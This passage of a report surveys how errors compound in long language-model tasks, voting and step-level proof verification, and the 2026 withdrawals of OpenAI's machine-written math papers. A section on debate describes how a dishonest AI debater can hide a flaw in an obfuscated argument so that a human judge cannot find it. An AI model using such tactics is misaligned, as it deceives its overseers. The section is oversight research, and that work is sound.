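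Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reject the assumption of equal rates. They cite a finding that only about 9 per cent of tokens in ordinary text depend much on distant context, and propose that these key tokens carry nearly all the risk. If an answer has k key tokens, its chance of being correct is then roughly (1 − e)ᵏ, with e now the error rate of a key token. Everything depends on how k grows. Take an answer of 10,000 tokens and a 1 per cent error rate on key tokens:

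- If 9 per cent of tokens are key, there are 900 of them, and the answer is correct about once in 8,500 attempts.
- If k grows as the square root of the length, there are 100, and the chance is 37 per cent.
- If k stops growing at 20, the chance is 82 per cent, and longer answers are no riskier.

Arbuzov and colleagues expect k to grow slowly or stop growing. They cite evidence that the share of key tokens is stable, which fits slow growth better. In that case, the decay is still exponential but about 11 times slower. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together, so slow growth remains a hypothesis.

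### How far a given accuracy reaches

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked how long a task can get before the chance of completing it without a mistake falls to a level s. If each step succeeds with probability p, the length H satisfies pᴴ = s, so H = ln s / ln p.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
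| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |

Raising accuracy per step from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds less than one point on a test of single steps, but it makes the half-success length ten times longer. Although this helps people who build such systems, a judge usually wants much better than even odds. At 99.9 per cent per step, a judge who needs to be 99 per cent sure that a chain has no errors can accept only 10 steps.

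The formula, like LeCun's, assumes constant step accuracy and no self-correction. Sinha and colleagues used it for intuition, then tested whether accuracy stays constant. They gave each model a dictionary of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model was given one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and in the main test the model answered without writing out any reasoning.

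Five of the seven models were almost perfect on the first turn. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per turn would not reach that point until turn 69. The models' accuracy on each new addition fell as the runs went on, even when the researchers ignored errors in the total carried over.

### Models that copy their own mistakes

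Either the growing text or the mistakes in it could have caused this fall. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect, but the smaller models still did worse than at the start, so length alone lowered their accuracy. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell in the large models too. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. It may happen because language models learn to continue a text in the way it has gone so far, so they tend to follow wrong sums with more wrong sums.

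The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their training may have taught them to aim for correct answers rather than likely continuations. The software also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have let the models approach each addition afresh. Removing the earlier turns also helped models that did not reason. A single chain of thought keeps all its earlier steps, so this result doesn't show that a reasoning model can ignore a mistake it made earlier in the same chain.

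Reasoning also let models do many additions in one turn. GPT-5 could add lists of up to 2,176 numbers with at least 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the length formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 9,750 additions. All three are 2025 models that their makers have since replaced.

Error-free runs get shorter when there is a rise in the strict error rate, which is the chance of a mistake when everything before it is right. Self-conditioning doesn't shorten them, because it can only begin after a first mistake. After that, it makes recovery less likely and tends to fill the run with errors, which at least makes the run easier to recognise as bad.

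### Long tasks that beat the prediction, and some that don't

Success rates on real tasks can fall faster with length than simple multiplication predicts. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) gave ten models 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. The shortest would take a person under five minutes and the longest over two hours. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8 per cent of the short tasks. If a long task were like four short ones in a row, Qwen3 would have completed 0.758⁴, or 33 per cent, of the long tasks, but it completed 22 per cent. Mistral Nemo completed 12 per cent of the medium tasks, compared with a predicted 29 per cent.

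Khanal and colleagues attribute these gaps to positively correlated errors, because a confused agent (a model that acts by using software tools) tends to stay confused. This explanation seems backwards, because correlation at a given step rate should push success above the prediction, as the 40-step example showed. Success below the prediction suggests that the parts of a long task are harder than short tasks, or that there are more parts than assumed. Khanal and colleagues assumed the factor of four, but a factor of 5.4 would account for Qwen3 30B's result exactly.

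The two cases are also unrepresentative. Of all ten models, eight did at least as well on long tasks as the same fourth power predicted. DeepSeek V3 completed 85 per cent against a predicted 74, and Mistral Small 3.2 completed 63 per cent against a predicted 30. The predictions are off partly because human working time is a poor measure of the number of steps. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes take an agent only four to eight actions, while software tasks of the same length take 15 to 25.

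In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) built chains of up to 20 linked jobs, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a reading. Across 19 models, the pass rate was 93 per cent on single jobs and 74 per cent on 20-job chains, leaving out groups of chains that no model passed. Models passed 20-job chains 33 percentage points more often than multiplying the single-job rates would predict.

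The chains were probably shorter than they looked. The links between jobs were sparse, and a typical successful run of a 20-job chain took only 14 actions, so multiplying 20 pass rates includes risks that the agent could avoid. In 77 per cent of the failed runs, the agent did all the work correctly and went wrong only in reporting the result, which does not look like a slow build-up of errors.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of such research, concludes that treating errors as independent is a useful baseline but not an established law. It offers an alternative in which some runs go well and others derail badly, with no reliable way yet to predict which will happen. The average success rate alone therefore gives a judge limited information about a particular run, but signs of derailment in that run are worth looking for.

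### Repairing mistakes and retrying steps

How often an agent recovers from mistakes may matter more than how often it makes them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run as clean, contaminated by a mistake, or failed. Suppose that after a mistake, each further step has a 10 per cent chance of making it fatal and a 40 per cent chance of repairing it. One mistake in five is then fatal. If the agent makes a mistake on 1 per cent of steps, 0.2 per cent of steps lead to failure, and the half-success length is about 350 steps, compared with about 70 if every mistake were fatal.

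Agents seem to be poor at such repairs. The same paper reports that, with the model and task held fixed, an agent that departed from the usual sequence of actions was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it again in its next action. The paper also draws on 2,518 runs from the collection in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), where people marked the first mistake in runs of 20 to 200 steps. The agents in these runs rarely caught their own errors.

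A system can instead check each result, keep it if it passes, and try again if it fails. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that retrying does not make the accepted results more accurate. Suppose a model gets a step right 90 per cent of the time, and the check passes every right result and a fifth of the wrong ones. Of 1,000 attempts, 900 right results and 20 wrong ones pass, so about 2.2 per cent of accepted results are wrong. Retrying the 80 rejected attempts produces more accepted results with the same share of errors. Over 100 steps, the chance that every accepted result is right is about 11 per cent.

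Guaranteeing 95 per cent reliability over 100 steps, without relying on later repairs, requires an error rate below about one in 1,950 among accepted results. With a check that accurate, retries add little work. In Liu and colleagues' example, the check rejects half of all attempts, each step allows up to 12 tries, and at most one accepted result in 5,000 is wrong. A 100-step chain then finishes correctly more than 95.6 per cent of the time and takes fewer than 200 attempts on average.

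The experiments don't test this theory. Four DeepSeek models solved the second of two mathematics problems 36.2 per cent of the time when given nothing from the first problem, 57.2 per cent when given its answer, and 58.3 per cent when given both its answer and its reasoning. But the two problems were unrelated, so the first answer was of no mathematical use for the second. The prompts also contained different instructions, which may explain the difference in success rates.

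### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) relied on voting instead of a separate check in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without placing a disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). In earlier tests, leading models usually failed beyond five or six disks when they had to write out the whole solution.

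The system, called MAKER, repeated this procedure for every move:

1. Ask the model GPT-4.1 mini for the next move only, giving it the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position.
2. Discard any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and ask again.
3. Count each remaining reply as a vote for a move and the position it leads to. Stop when one candidate is three votes ahead of every other.
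4. Use the winning position as the starting point for the next move.

All 1,048,575 moves were correct. The second step was useful because strange replies were often wrong. The error rate was around one in 1,000 for shorter replies but about one in 10 for those above roughly 700 tokens. In one long reply, the model stated that disk 2 could move although disk 1 was on top of it, then generated conflicting arguments until it hit the length limit.

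A simplified case shows why voting is so effective. Suppose there are only two candidates, and each vote independently goes to the right one with probability p. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead, and reverse every vote. The reversed sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original is more probable by a factor of (p/(1 − p))ᵏ, because it has k more right votes than wrong ones. Every winning sequence has a mirror image of this kind, so the odds that the right answer wins are (p/(1 − p))ᵏ to 1. The chance of getting all s steps right is therefore:

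P(no errors) = [1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]⁻ˢ

At 99 per cent accuracy per vote, the odds are 99 to 1 for a single vote and 99³, or 970,299, to 1 for a lead of three. Over 1,048,575 steps this gives:

| Required lead (k) | Average votes per step | Chance of an error-free run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | below 10⁻⁴⁵⁷⁶ |
| 2 | 2.0 | below 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 3 | 3.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 4.1 | 99% |

About one extra vote per step raises the chance from 34 to 99 per cent. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only a few more votes per step. A lead of three was enough for Meyerson and colleagues because GPT-4.1 mini was more than 99 per cent accurate on these moves.

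### Why the method suits puzzles better than research

Voting works best when a task splits into very small steps. If each reply contained 100 moves, each with a 99 per cent chance of being right, only 37 per cent of replies would be entirely right, and the computation needed to reach a reliable majority would rise steeply. In the Towers of Hanoi, each call needs only the current position and the previous move, and there is exactly one right reply, so a program can count matching votes. In a mathematical argument, by contrast, the next step may depend on a definition from 50 pages earlier, and there may be several good next steps, each with many possible wordings.

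The method also has to be known beforehand. Meyerson and colleagues gave the model a complete strategy in the prompt, which was to move the smallest disk clockwise every other turn and, on the turns between, make the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. They concede that a short program could follow the same strategy. Anyone could also have worked out the final position before the run. They were testing whether a model can follow instructions reliably, not whether it can find a method. When nobody knows the method, choosing one becomes another step, and a wrong choice can win the vote if it is common enough.

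Their early work on multiplication moves slightly closer to open problems because the system split up the problems itself, although multiplication also has a well-known method. The system solved every test problem with two five-digit numbers and 95 per cent of those with six-digit numbers.

Even with a known method, voting can fail on a few hard steps. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested models on Checkers Jumping, where equal numbers of red and blue pieces on a single row have to swap sides. With 13 of each colour, this takes 195 moves. OpenAI's o4-mini was almost always right at most positions but wrong more than half the time at a few, usually because it dropped one piece from a long block of identical ones. Voting makes errors on such steps more likely. If there are two candidates and 40 per cent of votes are right, the right answer has only a 23 per cent chance of winning when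 the winner needs a lead of three votes, and less than 2 per cent when it needs a lead of ten. With voting, o4-mini never completed the puzzle with 13 pieces of each colour.

Pushkin and Abbé's system, also called LEAD, first collects votes on the next move. If the votes differ, it has the model generate eight-move sequences from both the current position and the previous one. It discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made, then takes a new vote on that next move. This raised o4-mini's success on the 13-piece puzzle from zero to 76 per cent, but used almost five times as many tokens as ordinary voting.

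The earlier starting points help because a model can be more likely to get a hard step right when it starts a move or two before it. On its hardest step in the 15-piece puzzle, GPT-5.2 was right 50 per cent of the time when it started there, 74 per cent when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier. LEAD still accepts a wrong move if all the first votes are for it. Pushkin and Abbé also found that the hard positions differed between models, so asking a second model may help more than collecting extra votes from the first.

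### Estimating the error rate of a step

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues estimated the error rate from 10,000 random steps. They gave the model the correct position before each step and compared its reply with the known answer. Because everything before each sampled step is correct, this measures the strict error rate, which the length formula requires.

Even a sample of 10,000 steps leaves a wide range of possible half-success lengths. If a model makes 10 errors in those steps, its estimated error rate is 0.1 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.05 to 0.18 per cent. The half-success length could then be anywhere from about 380 to 1,440 steps. If the model makes no errors, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.03 per cent, and at that rate about a quarter of 1,000-step chains would contain an error.

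A random sample can also miss rare steps that the model always gets wrong. If one step in 10,000 is like this, a sample of 10,000 steps has a 37 per cent chance of containing none. A million-step run would contain about 100, and adding more votes would not correct them.

A tester can find steps that a model tends to get wrong by running the same steps more than once. If errors are independent and occur at rate e, two replies to the same step will both be wrong on about N × e² of N steps. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, that is about one step in the million-step run. Two runs on Meyerson and colleagues' 10,000 sampled steps had no errors in common, which is consistent with independence. In the full run, however, when the researchers included long replies and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes on a step were both wrong far more often than independence predicts. Discarding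 those replies removed some of the excess.

One step in that run needed 18 votes. The position listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but the two sampled wrong replies took the first disk listed to be the top one, so both chose the same illegal move. When wrong answers agree, a tester should look for a shared misreading like this.

Repeating whole questions gives similar information. In Liu and colleagues' arithmetic tests, a small DeepSeek model solved 8 per cent of three-digit additions in base 7 on its first attempt, but 98 per cent within 32 attempts. It solved no base-7 multiplications with seven or more digits in 32 attempts. Both first-attempt scores were very low, and only repetition showed that the addition failures varied from run to run while the multiplication failures persisted.

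All these estimates depend on known solutions. On an unsolved problem, a tester has no correct positions to start from and no answers to compare with. The tester can measure the error rate on similar solved problems, but the new problem may well contain harder steps than any of them. To find an error in work on the new problem, the tester has to examine the steps themselves.

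## Checking the steps of an argument written in ordinary language

The easiest way to check a piece of reasoning is to check only its answer. This works when the tester has an answer key or can confirm the answer directly, for example by multiplying the proposed factors of 8,051. It does not work for a new theorem, because the proof is usually the main reason to believe the conclusion. Such proofs must be checked step by step, and language models now do much of this checking, although in tests published in 2026 even strong models accepted many faulty proofs.

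### Right answers from wrong steps

Take the claim that if n is an odd number, then n² − 1 is a multiple of 8. Here is a short proof:

1. Since n is odd, it equals 2k + 1 for some whole number k.
2. So n² − 1 = 4k² + 4k, which is a multiple of 4.
3. It is also a multiple of 2.
4. Any multiple of both 4 and 2 is a multiple of 8, so n² − 1 is a multiple of 8.

The first three steps are correct but the fourth is not, since 12 is a multiple of both 4 and 2. The claim itself is true. Someone who tests it on 3, 5 and 7 gets 8, 24 and 48, and has no reason to suspect the proof. (A correct proof rewrites 4k² + 4k as 4 × k × (k + 1) and notes that either k or k + 1 is even.)

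Plausible reasoning can also end in a wrong answer. Suppose a car drives to a town at 30 miles an hour and returns by the same road at 60. Its average speed is 40, because it spends twice as long at the lower speed. Averaging the two speeds gives 45, which seems right because both journeys cover the same distance.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained models on grade-school math problems with feedback on either the final answer or each step. Both kinds of feedback led to similar rates of wrong answers, but to get sound reasoning as well, they needed feedback on the steps or a trained model that imitated it. They reduced the share of right-answer solutions that contained faulty reasoning from 14.0 per cent, in the best earlier system, to 3.4 per cent.

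Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used harder, competition-style problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. People labelled about 800,000 steps in solutions that a model had written. The team trained one verifier on step labels and another on final answers, then had each choose the best of 1,860 attempts at each problem. The verifier trained on steps chose an attempt with the right final answer 78.2 per cent of the time, compared with 72.4 per cent for the other verifier and 69.6 per cent for taking the most common answer.

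### How a step-level verifier works

A step-level verifier first has to split the text into steps, which is difficult because one sentence of a research paper may contain several inferences. It then has to establish what each step may assume. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) allows a step to rest on earlier statements in the proof, outside results, and trivial rules of logic and algebra. Once a case ends, later steps cannot use the assumptions made for it. Each outside result needs its own proof or a precise citation.

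Sun's program has a model write a step out in more detail, following the same reasoning, and list everything the step relies on, instead of asking it whether the step looks right. In the proof about odd numbers, the model would have to list "any multiple of both 4 and 2 is a multiple of 8" as a claim that needs support, and would find no support for it.

Every step starts as open. The program marks it verified when the detailed version is complete, or flawed when it finds a specific error, such as a false statement or a misapplied theorem. It then rechecks each supposed flaw and reopens the step if the problem was only wording or an unstated convention. It accepts a proof only if it has verified every step. It rejects a proof if it confirms a flaw or if it has resumed work five times in a row without progress. A judge who receives a rejection should find out which of these happened, because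 failure to verify a step is much weaker evidence against a proof than a definite error.

Sun tested the program on 21 research-level proofs that experts had already judged. An ordinary request to check the whole proof caught eight of the ten invalid ones. The two it missed presented false claims about unfamiliar mathematics in a rigorous-looking form. The step-level program rejected all ten, but failed to verify three of the 11 valid proofs. One of these three relied on a certain group being "linear", meaning that matrices can represent it, which specialists take for granted. The model lacked this convention and did not add the assumption. Rejecting all ten invalid proofs is encouraging, but with so few proofs the true rate of false acceptance could still be as high as 26 per cent.

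Many verifiers stop at the first error, since later steps may depend on it. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, ask models for the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if there is none. A model that rejects a flawed solution but gives the wrong step number gets no credit. However, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, found that model-written proofs often contain a minor slip before a more serious failure. They had experts read each proof to the end and separate fatal errors, which invalidate the argument, from recoverable ones, which a small correction would fix.

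The verifier must also combine its verdicts on the steps. Usually it rejects a proof if it judges any step to be wrong, so it is more likely to reject a long proof by mistake. A verifier that wrongly rejects 1 per cent of valid steps, independently, will reject about a third of sound 40-step proofs. Checking each supposed flaw a second time is so useful because it can catch these mistakes.

### False acceptance and false rejection

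A verifier can make two kinds of mistake. False acceptance means passing an invalid proof, and false rejection means failing a valid one. A single accuracy figure hides the difference, and a verifier that passes everything never makes a false rejection. Kong and colleagues measured both on 888 proofs that models had written for undergraduate and doctoral-level problems. These are some of their results:

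| Model | Invalid proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected with a sound explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 27% | 21% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29% | 22% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35% | 33% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 6% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 4% | 35% |

Claude Opus 4.8 was better than GPT-5.5 at accepting valid proofs but much worse at rejecting invalid ones, even though it wrote proofs nearly as well. All these models have since had successors. Kong and colleagues kept plausible proofs on which repeated runs of a verifier disagreed, so error rates on ordinary proofs are probably lower.

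GPT-5.5 rejected 73 per cent of the invalid proofs, but in about a quarter of those rejections its explanation didn't match the fault that the experts had found (see the last column). In those cases, an author who fixed only the reported error would still have an invalid proof.

How far to trust a pass depends on the share of submitted proofs that are valid as well as on the verifier. If half are valid, then at the rates in the table a proof that passes Claude Opus 4.8 has about a 61 per cent chance of being valid, and one that passes GPT-5.5 about a 75 per cent chance. If 90 per cent are valid, the figures rise to 93 and 96 per cent. A pass is therefore least trustworthy for weak authors and very hard problems, where a judge most needs it.

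*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared two leading models with four smaller ones on human-graded competition proofs. The main score was the average of the share of valid proofs accepted and the share of invalid proofs rejected. It ranged from 76.6 per cent for the 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 to 87.7 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Nearly all the difference between the two groups came from accepting invalid proofs, which the smaller models did at a rate 13.3 percentage points higher on average. The rates of rejecting valid proofs differed by only 1.1 points.

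Naik and colleagues found two common patterns in the false acceptances. Sometimes the verifier repeated the faulty reasoning and accepted it. At other times it detected a gap, filled it with its own argument, and accepted the proof as if the author had supplied that argument. One of their prompts makes use of the second pattern by instructing the model to repair the proof and to reject it if it needed any real repair.

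Naik and colleagues then searched for prompts that would expose as many errors as possible. The 120-billion-parameter model GPT-OSS found 137 of 140 known errors with 12 prompts, and 108 with the strictest single prompt. But some of these prompts rejected up to 37 per cent of correct proofs. To build a usable verifier, they chose a different set of 12 calls, five of which repeated one general prompt, and accepted a proof if at least eight calls passed it. On one set of proofs, this raised the smallest Qwen model's score from 75.5 to 85.2 per cent. The share of proofs on which three repeated judgements agreed rose from 77 to 92 per cent.

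### Changing how strict a verifier is

Rewording a verifier's prompt can make the verifier much stricter without making it better. In Naik and colleagues' comparison, a prompt to check every step strictly lowered GPT-5.2's score by about 27 per cent because the model rejected so many correct proofs. They suggest that a model reading line by line may miss how a later part of the proof resolves an apparent inconsistency. A verifier therefore probably needs to consider the whole proof when it checks each part.

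Zhou and colleagues found that a model's strictness as a verifier can be partly detected inside it before it gives its reasons. They studied Qwen3-8B, a small model that checks one step per paragraph. One solution simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44 instead of x + 59, and the model repeated the mistake and approved the step. In another case, it rejected a correct calculation of a rectangle's area over a quibble about how the diagram labelled the sides. In both cases, the model seemed to lean towards a verdict first and then give reasons to support it.

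To test this, they compared the model's activations just before each verdict in runs where it caught a given error and runs where it missed that error. They then added the difference to the activations in new runs, much as Esakkiraja and colleagues did with decisions about tools. The model became stricter and began to recalculate where it had previously just agreed. But when they applied the change everywhere, the model also rejected more correct solutions.

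The improved method first uses a probe to predict whether the whole solution is right, then makes the model stricter or more lenient accordingly. It did about as well as taking several verdicts and voting, with between a seventh and a quarter of the computation. A judge should still be a little wary of it, because a verifier that becomes more lenient when a solution looks right may also do so when the solution contains a well-disguised error.

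A fairer way to compare verifiers is to fix the false rejection rate and see how many invalid proofs each one catches. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports such a comparison for OSVerify, a system Liu helps to develop. One agent divides the proof into parts and proposes possible errors. A second agent checks each possible error separately and classifies it as not real, minor or substantial. The design relies on an earlier finding that models which fail to locate an error can often correct it once shown where it is.

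These are the shares of invalid proofs each method caught while wrongly rejecting at most 5 per cent of valid ones. The underlying model was again the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS, a deliberately weak choice.

| Method | Putnam competition proofs | Research-level proofs |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict from the model | 0% | 0% |
| Vote among 16 verdicts | 38% | 36% |
| OSVerify | 70% | 58% |
| OSVerify with extra training | 90% | 62% |

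The zeros mean that a method could meet the limit only by passing every proof. The research-level set had just 35 valid proofs, so the limit allowed a method to wrongly reject only one. A verdict on one more proof could change these figures noticeably, but OSVerify's advantage over voting is large on both sets.

Voting helps least when every run misses the same error. The verifier that Kong and colleagues trained for their own scoring accepts a proof only if all eight of its verdicts are favourable. If each run independently missed 30 per cent of invalid proofs, fewer than one invalid proof in 10,000 would pass all eight, but real runs are not independent. Liu describes an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory, in which leading models found no errors over 12 rounds of checking. OSVerify then found an error that affected three places in the draft.

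### Steps that a model writes and then rejects

Models sometimes write invalid steps that they can recognise as invalid. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, asked models for proofs in a very small logical language, so that a program could check every step. They separately asked the same models whether a given conclusion followed from given premises. The models often rejected inferences that they had used in their own proofs. Arkoudas and Batzoglou call this epistemic instability, and they found a lot of it even in the strongest models they tested.

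The result is clearer in this setting than it would be in ordinary prose, because all the premises are explicit and a program checks whether the step is valid. It may arise because a model writing a proof favors steps that lead to a particular conclusion. Asking about the step separately would remove that bias.

Someone who doubts a proof can use this by copying a key step and its premises into a new conversation, leaving out the statement being proved. If the model rejects the step, it is worth checking, though it may still be correct, because the person may have left out a premise, such as the convention about linear groups in Sun's example. If the model accepts the step, that is only weak evidence that the step is correct, since the model may be making the same mistake twice.

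### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the cases so far, a careful checker could recognise the error. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) described a harder case called the obfuscated arguments problem. They were working on debate, a proposed method for supervising AI in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. One debater splits its claim into smaller claims. The other picks one that it considers false, and they repeat the process with that claim until they reach one small enough for the judge to check. The judge therefore needs to examine only one path through a huge argument.

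This works if the honest debater can tell which smaller claim is false. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. The debater divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into a million ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. The honest debater can quickly test whether the number is prime and learn that it isn't, but the test doesn't reveal a factor, and finding one may take far more computation than either debater has. Picking a range at random gives the honest debater a one in a million chance of finding the false claim. The dishonest debater can make this argument without knowing which claim is false.

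The honest debater could tell the judge that the argument must be wrong somewhere, without being able to say where. But a dishonest debater could say the same about a correct argument that a number is prime. The two cases look the same to a judge who sees only the million claims, each very likely to be true. For prime numbers, the judge could run the quick test to find out which debater is right. The problem is serious when the honest debater knows the answer but has no short way to show it.

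Ordinary step-level checking has the same weakness. A verifier could be right that each claim is very likely and still be wrong to accept them all, as with the raffle tickets.

### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) proposed in reply a protocol that no longer requires the opponent to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, splits the claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover must then challenge the estimates as too high or too low, and the debate continues with one of the smaller claims.

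In the example, the estimator can assign each range a one in a million chance of containing a factor. Together, these estimates imply that there is a factor somewhere, so the claim that the number is prime fails. To defend the claim, the prover would have to show that particular estimates are wrong, which it can't do without knowing where the factor is. The estimator therefore needs only probabilities that the prover can't improve on, and these can be much easier to produce than the factor.

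This is a problem for honest provers. Suppose the number is prime, but the estimator gives each range a one in a million chance of containing a factor. Each estimate is almost exactly right, but together the small errors are enough to defeat a true claim. To defend it, the prover would have to win an argument about an error of one part in a million.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the argument is stable, which roughly means that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims make only a small difference to the probability of the conclusion. An argument that needs all of 100 independent claims to be true is unstable. If each claim is 99.9 per cent likely, the conclusion is about 90 per cent likely, but lowering each claim by one percentage point lowers the conclusion to 33 per cent. An argument that needs any seven of ten independent claims to be true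 is more stable. If each claim is 95 per cent likely, the conclusion is 99.9 per cent likely, and lowering each claim by one percentage point lowers the conclusion only to 99.8 per cent.

In prover-estimator debate, an honest prover with a stable argument can provably win, and a good estimator can provably stop a prover from winning with a false claim. In both cases the honest side needs computing power comparable to its opponent's, whereas in earlier forms of debate it might have needed vastly more. The proof assumes that the judge is reliable on the smallest claims and that the debaters play well. It doesn't show that AI systems would learn to play this way.

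The main open question is whether enough true conclusions have stable arguments. A medical or historical claim supported by many overlapping pieces of evidence might well have one. A long mathematical proof in which every step is necessary is not stable, at least in its usual form, so this protocol is unlikely to replace careful checking of proofs.

### OpenAI's First Proof submissions

In February 2026, experts changed their judgement of a set of machine-written proofs within days. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* describes First Proof, ten research problems that 11 mathematicians released on 5 February. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten and published its attempts on 14 February.

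Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) revised the company's assessment. OpenAI had believed that its attempt at problem 2 was likely correct, but concluded that it was wrong after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. It thought that at least five other attempts had a high chance of being correct, while several were still under review. Liu reports that experts eventually judged about five to be correct. Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system, tried the same problems, and a majority of assessors judged six of its attempts correct, though the experts did not always agree.

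These counts don't measure what the model could do alone. OpenAI says its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising, and asked it to expand parts of some proofs after experts had commented. For some problems, people chose the best of several attempts. This usually improves the result, but it can also favour an attempt with a flaw that is hard to see over one with an obvious flaw. The chosen attempt therefore needs a fresh check by someone who didn't help choose it.

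### 722 manuscripts and one sign error

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, says that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results came with proofs in Lean, and readers had only the text for the rest.

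The next day the company withdrew three manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two used a construction that depended on that argument. A verifier that assumed the first paper's result might have passed the other two, because all their later steps could have been valid. A judge checking a paper that relies on other new papers has to check those as well.

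OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. The changes included repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer hypotheses and one updated citation, according to Retraction Watch. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, was not surprised that one error had spread to three papers and suspected that people would find more.

Accounts differ on who found the problems. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports the company's statement that an internal audit discovered them, while Infobae, relying on Scientific American, says outside experts found the error behind the withdrawals. This matters because finding only one fatal error would be reassuring if an audit had carefully checked all 722 manuscripts, but worrying if a reader had happened to notice it after looking at only a few.

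### What the counts say about an error rate

Three withdrawals out of 722 manuscripts is 0.4 per cent, and 17 withdrawals and revisions is 2.4 per cent. These figures count only problems that somebody found and the company acted on within about a day, so the share of manuscripts with errors could be much larger. It could be smaller only if some of the revisions corrected no error. If people had properly checked only 100 manuscripts by then, three withdrawals would be 3 per cent of those checked.

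Few people had time to check many of the manuscripts. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 in his own field, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a proof in Lean. The texts are also difficult, which slows checking further. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes recent papers from AI companies as almost impenetrable to human minds. When hardly anyone can follow the papers, finding few errors in them is weak evidence that they are right.

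The number of errors also depends on what counts as an error. The three withdrawals came from a single mistake, so they should count as one error in a study of how often the model makes mistakes, but as three for a reader deciding which papers to trust. The 14 revisions range from repairing proofs to updating a single citation, so adding them to the withdrawals mixes faults of very different importance.

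A stricter search gives a very different figure. Liu reports that OSVerify examined 11 OpenAI preprints on central problems and found a nontrivial mistake in every one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but all 11 main conclusions survived revision. These findings are compatible with the low rate of withdrawals, because most errors in a proof can be repaired. They also support the expectation of Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, quoted by Infobae, that most of the results will turn out correct or fixable and that some will contain possibly serious errors. The 11 prominent papers are too few, and too unlike the others, to give an error rate for all 722.

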